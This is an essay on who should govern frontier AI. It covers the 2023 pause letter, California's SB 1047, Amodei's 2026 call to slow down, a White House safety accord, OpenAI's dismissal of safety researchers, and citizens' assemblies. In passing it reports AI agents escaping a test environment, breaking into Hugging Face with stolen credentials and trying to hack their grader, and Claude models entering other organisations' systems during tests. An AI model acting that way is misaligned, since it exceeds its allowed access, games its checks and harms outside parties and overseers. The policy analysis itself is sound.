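The Pentagon dispute was about what one customer could do with one company's models. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for slower improvement of all frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. By then the people who build these models had been leading voices on how to govern them for more than three years, and they had often contradicted one another.

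### Two statements in 2023

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on technological dangers, published an open letter called "Pause Giant AI Experiments". The signatories asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. They wrote that decisions such as whether to risk losing control of civilisation "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". Yoshua Bengio, who with Hinton had done much of the early work on deep learning, signed it, as did Elon Musk, who had registered an AI company two weeks earlier. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, but no leading laboratory paused.

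On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks" such as pandemics and nuclear war. This time Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed. So did Bengio, and Hinton, who had left Google that month to talk freely about the dangers. The statement was easy for company leaders to sign because it named no policy or date.

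Congress was already asking builders for policies. On 16 May Altman told a Senate committee that the government should create an agency to license powerful models. Senator John Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to run it. Altman said he loved his current job. When Kennedy asked for other names, Altman offered to send recommendations. The exchange is a clear example of what Mittelsteadt calls "technical deference", because a senator was inviting a company to suggest its own regulator.

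Amodei now thinks the pause proposed in 2023 "made little sense back then" because nobody could have used the time well. He wrote in 2026 that studying the dangers of such weak models would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. That is a fair point about laboratory research, but the signatories also wanted time to set up regulators and auditors. Legislators could have started on that in 2023 even though the models were weak.

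### SB 1047

In 2024 California's legislature took up a bill, SB 1047, that covered models costing more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, hire outside auditors and protect employees who reported dangers. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer whose model contributed to mass deaths or to certain kinds of damage totaling at least $500 million.

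Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks, but they disagreed about the bill. Hinton and Bengio supported it, while LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, opposed it. So did Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, whose image collection ImageNet helped start the deep learning boom, as well as OpenAI, Google and Meta. After the sponsor accepted many of Anthropic's amendments, the company said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. More than 100 employees of leading AI companies wrote in support, many of them contradicting their employers.

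Legislators therefore could not just defer to the experts, who disagreed. The supporters thought that models might soon help somebody attack a power grid or build a biological weapon, while LeCun thought that existing systems were nowhere near such abilities. Knowledge of neural networks is relevant to that dispute, but in 2024 nobody had the measurements to settle it. Li objected mainly because she expected developers to stop publishing their models if they could be held liable for what strangers did with them, which would leave universities with less to study. Training neural networks teaches people little about how companies respond to lawsuits. How much innovation to give up for protection against an uncertain catastrophe was a question of values, on which technical expertise gives no special authority.

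The credentials had some use. Two of the field's founders supported the bill, so nobody could fairly dismiss the worry as ignorance of the technology, and LeCun's opposition did the same for the other side. But credentials could only show that both sides deserved a hearing, and legislators still had to compare the two sides' reasons.

Both houses passed the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, objecting that it judged models by their cost and ignored how risky their uses were. He then asked Li, along with another computer scientist and a former judge, to lead a report on what to do instead. They recommended openness about safety practices and protection for whistleblowers, and a year after the veto Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53. It required large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, and it protected some employees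 who spoke up. The experts had disagreed much more about when to punish a developer than about what the public should know.

### Amodei's call to slow down

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped from a test environment. The agents had used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to get information they needed for a task. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

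In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. First, he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. The second reason was the attack on Hugging Face, in which the agents had also tried to hack the program that graded them. He worried that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

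Company leaders are well placed to know how much of their own research AI is doing. The botnet is a forecast, and whether it comes true depends as much on how quickly the owners of the world's computers repair them as on how capable the agents become. Amodei presented it as a worry, and by September 2027 everyone will be able to see whether anything like it has happened. He also thought that if slowing down gained "even an extra year or two", researchers could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He gave no evidence that would let a reader check this estimate of how fast safety research can go.

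He did not ask anyone to stop training models. Anthropic would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and he wanted governments to make its competitors do the same. He wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments to seek an agreement that included authoritarian states. Competitors who agree to hold back their products risk breaking antitrust law, so companies cannot safely agree to limit the rate of progress without government help.

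Altman agreed within hours and made the same promise about evaluators, and Musk wrote "Dario is right" (Landemore and Tang, *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, 2026). More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had called on Washington to back an international slowdown.

President Trump refused. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that he told reporters "whoever wins AI, wins" and blamed "negative forces" for raising the subject. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) reports that he also threatened to use federal "CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" against any company that slowed its work. An elected president has a far better claim than Amodei to decide whether the law should limit the speed of AI research, but Trump's threat went beyond that decision. A company that slows its own work is declining to make something,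 much as Norbert Wiener declined to share his report, and the public loses nothing it was entitled to.

Trump's argument also relies on a forecast that a slower America would lose to China and that the loser could not catch up. Amodei takes this danger seriously too. His November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

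### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the administration's new name for AI. The signatories were Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks that they accepted:

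- controls on each model during training and use, including controls to stop it from hacking into other systems
- an internal team to check that the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports

The accord created no new legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" (Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

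On 4 October Trump named a task force to oversee AI policy, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Another of its vice chairs is Emil Michael, who had negotiated with Amodei for the Pentagon. On 3 December its members met the six companies and agreed on the first dates.

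| Deadline | What each company agreed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance |

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies will also write the minimum standards themselves. The administration thus kept the decision about pace but let the companies decide what counts as safe, the question they know best and on which they most need checking.

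Austin notes that Ferguson's agency was already investigating several of the signatories and announced this the morning after the ceremony. The accord lets the companies meet to agree on safety standards, which looks like permission under antitrust law, but the administration could still prosecute an agreement it disliked, such as one to slow AI development.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

By 2 October the press was reporting that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, and that some sensitive material might have gone to an outside safety organisation (Tech Times UK, *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information*, 2026). The three then wrote to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and published the letter. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts on 9 October (Chan, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers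 in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say what information it meant.

Korbak said OpenAI told him it had fired him for the way he communicated with METR, an evaluator the company itself had brought in. He said talking to METR was his job and that he received no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and the letter said he had removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. They feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly.

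Both accounts could be partly true, since a researcher can break a confidentiality rule for a good reason, and a company can enforce a legitimate rule more readily against people it finds troublesome. As with Oppenheimer in 1954, outsiders cannot separate the security charge from the policy disagreement. OpenAI has good reason to protect its methods, but it could have described the kind of material involved without revealing any of it. Until it does, other employees have to guess what they can safely tell an evaluator.

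### The builders' commercial interest

AI companies have a large financial stake in the rules and have spent heavily to influence who writes them. Leading the Future, a fund that opposes strict state laws on AI, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its main backers were Brockman, who gave his own money, and Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. The fund set out to defeat Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress who had sponsored a state AI safety law. In February 2026 Anthropic, which was calling for more regulation, gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who want AI safeguards. The same month the *New York Times* reported that Meta was preparing to spend $65 million, mostly on state elections. These early sums came to about $210 million for the 2026 elections, only a tenth of it from Anthropic.

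Warnings of danger can also serve a company's interests. They suggest that its product is powerful, and they may lead to costly rules that hurt small competitors more than large ones. Basu reports that Anthropic's leaked share prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and also warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The prospectus is poor evidence of either sincerity or salesmanship, because companies that sell shares must tell investors about serious risks. Amodei's own essay is more revealing. He promised that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice "commercial advantage", so the plan would require little sacrifice from a company that is already ahead, provided its competitors slow down as well.

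The reply is that an interest gives people a reason to check a claim, but not to assume it is false. Those who call the dangers exaggerated have as much money at stake and have spent more on elections. Many of the 1,300 employees presumably hold shares in the companies they want to slow down. In 1976, the Cambridge review board handled biologists' career interests sensibly by listening to the biologists and leaving the decision to people without such interests. Amodei himself said in a September interview that "for too long the industry lied" about the risks (CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*).

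### Present harms

Other critics say that talk of extinction draws attention away from people AI is already hurting. After the 2023 pause letter, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other researchers replied that the real problems were exploited workers, the taking of people's data, and the concentration of power in a few companies. Austin adds mental health effects and risks to children. Most AI researchers also worry more about other things than extinction, since only about 3% of those in the University College London survey named existential risk as their greatest worry.

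The best evidence on whether warnings of AI catastrophe crowd out concern about present harms comes from experiments by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich, published in 2025. They showed more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain headlines about AI catastrophe, present harms such as bias, or AI's benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which still concerned them more.

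The finding about the public's worries may not carry over to legislators, who have limited time. California's record is mildly reassuring, because Newsom signed 17 other bills on generative AI, including several on deepfakes, in the month before he vetoed SB 1047. The White House accord gives the critics more support. It lists models that escape control, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical threats as dangers, and Mascellino's account of it doesn't mention jobs or children. The two lists of harms are also starting to overlap. AI agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, and Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems during tests.

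### "No one"

In November 2025 an interviewer for the CBS programme *60 Minutes* asked Amodei who had elected him and Altman to make such decisions. "No one. Honestly, no one," he said, adding that he was deeply uncomfortable with a few companies and a few people making them. Two months later he wrote that AI companies were the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments, though he found this "somewhat awkward" to say as the head of one (Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026)).

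Acknowledging the objection does not answer it, and the journalist Garrison Lovely makes the strongest version of it in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (2026). He argues that a legitimate process would begin by asking whether to build frontier AI at all, and that Amodei has already decided this for everyone else, leaving the public only to suggest adjustments. His example is an exercise in which Anthropic and a nonprofit asked about 1,000 Americans to help revise the written principles that guide Claude. He compares it to market research because Anthropic remained free to ignore the results.

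Amodei answers that he has always wanted "legitimate democratic processes" to govern AI and that nobody should sacrifice self-determination for efficiency (Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). When CBS asked in September whether he would hand the technology over to governments, he said he was unsure but could imagine several elected governments overseeing it jointly, which he called "the work of years". He feared that a single government could abuse it as easily as a single company could. Lovely points out that Amodei also thinks extremely powerful AI could arrive in 2027, well before such oversight would exist.

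The objection applies to some things builders do and not others. When Amodei publishes an essay or testifies to Congress, he needs no more of a mandate than any other citizen. When Anthropic admits evaluators, it binds only itself. A private agreement among the leading companies on how fast AI may improve would be different, because it would decide the pace for everyone, including patients waiting for a treatment that AI might help find. A company that decides to build something it thinks might kill everyone also imposes a risk on people it never asked. A licence or a law could at least put that choice to a legislature.

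### What outsiders cannot see

The main reply to all these complaints is that only the people who work in the laboratories know what goes on there, so they have to describe it. The *New York Times* reported in September that OpenAI's executives had brushed aside internal warnings months before its models began hacking other systems. Axios reported in November that increasingly capable internal models had led employees at Anthropic and OpenAI to ask whether some could ever be safely released. In both cases the public learned of the concern from people inside the companies.

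Franck and his colleagues could make the same argument in 1945, when the bomb was secret. But AI laboratories are not secret in the way Los Alamos was, and a legislature can require them to publish more of what they know. Voters would then depend much less on the builders' word.

Disclosure is the easiest way to do this. Laws could require companies to report dangerous incidents and the results of safety tests, including tests on models that only their staff use. Anthropic's reports already run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei concedes that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, takes this as an admission that a long report may be incomplete. A fixed list of questions would make it harder for companies to omit awkward answers.

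Outside evaluators can look for what a report omits. Anthropic has begun working with evaluators who have access similar to an employee's. In his November essay, Amodei proposed a law requiring this, along with risk assessments, testing and audits, speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without human control, and broader measures to control the pace of frontier development. Landemore and Tang object that rivals, and especially rival governments, will not trust evaluators whom the laboratories hire and who apply the laboratories' own thresholds. A public body could choose the evaluators, set the thresholds and bill the company. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are instead setting up their own standards authority. They say they have modelled it on the organisation through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves, but Austin points out that the Securities and Exchange Commission,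 a government agency, supervises the brokers' body, while nobody would supervise this one.

Employees may know about a problem that no report has disclosed and no evaluator has found. Until May 2024 OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise it, and threatened to take away the shares of those who refused. California's 2025 law protected employees who reported a catastrophic danger to the attorney general, to federal authorities or to certain people inside the company. It did not cover reports to private evaluators such as METR, so it would do little for an employee dismissed for talking to one. Legislators could extend the protection to reports made to accredited evaluators and let an independent body hear disputes about what an employee shared. This would also protect companies, which could prove a breach without publishing their secrets.

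### A citizens' assembly on the pace of AI

Better information would not settle who should decide. Hélène Landemore, a political scientist at Yale University, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of the AI laboratories and national governments. Organisers of such assemblies choose members by lot so that the group resembles the population, and the members hear from experts and discuss a question before making recommendations. Ireland used one before its 2018 referendum on abortion, and in 2024 Belgium brought together 60 randomly chosen residents to discuss AI.

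Landemore and Tang start from the fact that company leaders who want to slow down cannot simply agree to do so. They compare the race to Rousseau's stag hunt. If all the hunters hold their places, they will catch a stag and eat for days, but any of them can leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal. They all prefer the stag, and a hunter goes after the hare only when he stops trusting the others to stay.

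Suppose, with invented numbers, that slowing down is worth 4 to each of two rivals if both do it and nothing to one that does it alone, while racing is worth 3 to each if both race. The important figure is then how much a company or country gains by racing while its rival holds back.

| Chance that the rival slows down | Value of slowing down | Value of racing, if a lone lead is worth 3 | Value of racing, if a lone lead is worth 6 |
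|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| 90% | 3.6 | 3.0 | 5.7 |

If a lone lead is worth only 3, inspectors can make slowing down the better choice by raising each side's confidence in the other from 50% to 90%. If it is worth 6, racing is better however much the rivals trust each other, a situation game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. Trump's remark that whoever wins AI wins implies that the lead is worth 6. Landemore and Tang think a lead that might ruin everyone is worth much less. They believe that evaluators could verify a slowdown and that an assembly could be a witness all sides trust, but neither would persuade a government that sees the lead as decisive to slow down.

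The American public seems closer to Landemore and Tang than to the president. Hendrix collected five national polls from 2026.

| Poll | Choices offered | Too fast, slow down or stop | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January | Too quickly, about right, too slowly | 59% | 54% |
| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | Stop, slow down, keep the pace, speed up | 55% | 41% |
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | Stop or slow down until someone can evaluate safety, keep the pace, move faster | 77% | Not published |
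| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | Too fast, about right, not fast enough | 64% | 54% |
| Economist/YouGov, 2–5 October | Too quickly, about right, too slowly | 71% | 59% |

The two polls on what companies should do came about a week apart and differ by 22 points. Quinnipiac's wording included a reason to slow down and a point at which to start again, which probably explains much of the difference. None of the five questions mentioned China or the downsides of delay. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and a slower pace could cause other families to lose people in the same way. The polls show that most Americans are uneasy, but not how many would still want a slowdown after considering its possible downsides.

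Governments usually consult the public by inviting written comments. In 2025 Susan Ariel Aaronson and a colleague at George Washington University compared how the United States, Colombia and Australia had done this for AI policy. Fewer than 1% of people in each country took part, and officials showed little sign of responding to the comments they received. The low participation is less of a concern, since 1% of Americans is more than three million people and hardly any consultation attracts that many. The lack of response matters more, because people have little reason to comment if nobody explains what happened to earlier comments. Relying on whoever chooses to write also favours companies and campaigners with staff to do it.

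An assembly chosen by lot avoids that bias and gives its members time to learn. But its members are not elected either, and voters cannot remove them. The Cambridge review board had power because an elected council asked for its advice and then voted to make that advice law. A global assembly has no legislature to enact its recommendations, so it would have to rely on governments that had agreed beforehand to respond to them. Even national assemblies depend on governments in this way. President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's 2019–2020 climate convention "without filter", then dropped or weakened many of them.

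### What technologists would do in an assembly

Technologists would testify to such an assembly but would vote only if chosen by lot. The organisers should call people who disagree, as Cambridge did. If California had held an assembly on SB 1047, Hinton and LeCun could have questioned each other in front of it, and members would have heard which of their disagreements were about neural networks and which were about companies, courts or acceptable risk. Economists, security officials, doctors and people whose jobs are at stake would have to testify too. Whoever picks the witnesses has a lot of influence, so an assembly should be able to call its own.

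Members could then decide, for example, how much evidence a company must produce before it lets AI systems design their successors with little supervision. Engineers would say whether any existing test could supply that evidence, and evaluators would report whether a particular company had passed the test. Technologists would also have to build the tools for checking compliance with a slowdown, since no assembly could trust an agreement that nobody can verify.

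The builders' best objection to public deliberation is that it takes too long. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. The Cambridge board took about four months, while Amodei thought in September that a disastrous swarm might be six months away. An assembly would be too slow to decide whether to release a particular model, but it could set the conditions for release in advance and meet again when the technology changes.

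Members would also need to hear from people inside the companies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni would be obvious witnesses on whether OpenAI's systems can still be monitored, but they could answer fully only if the law barred the company from suing them over their testimony.
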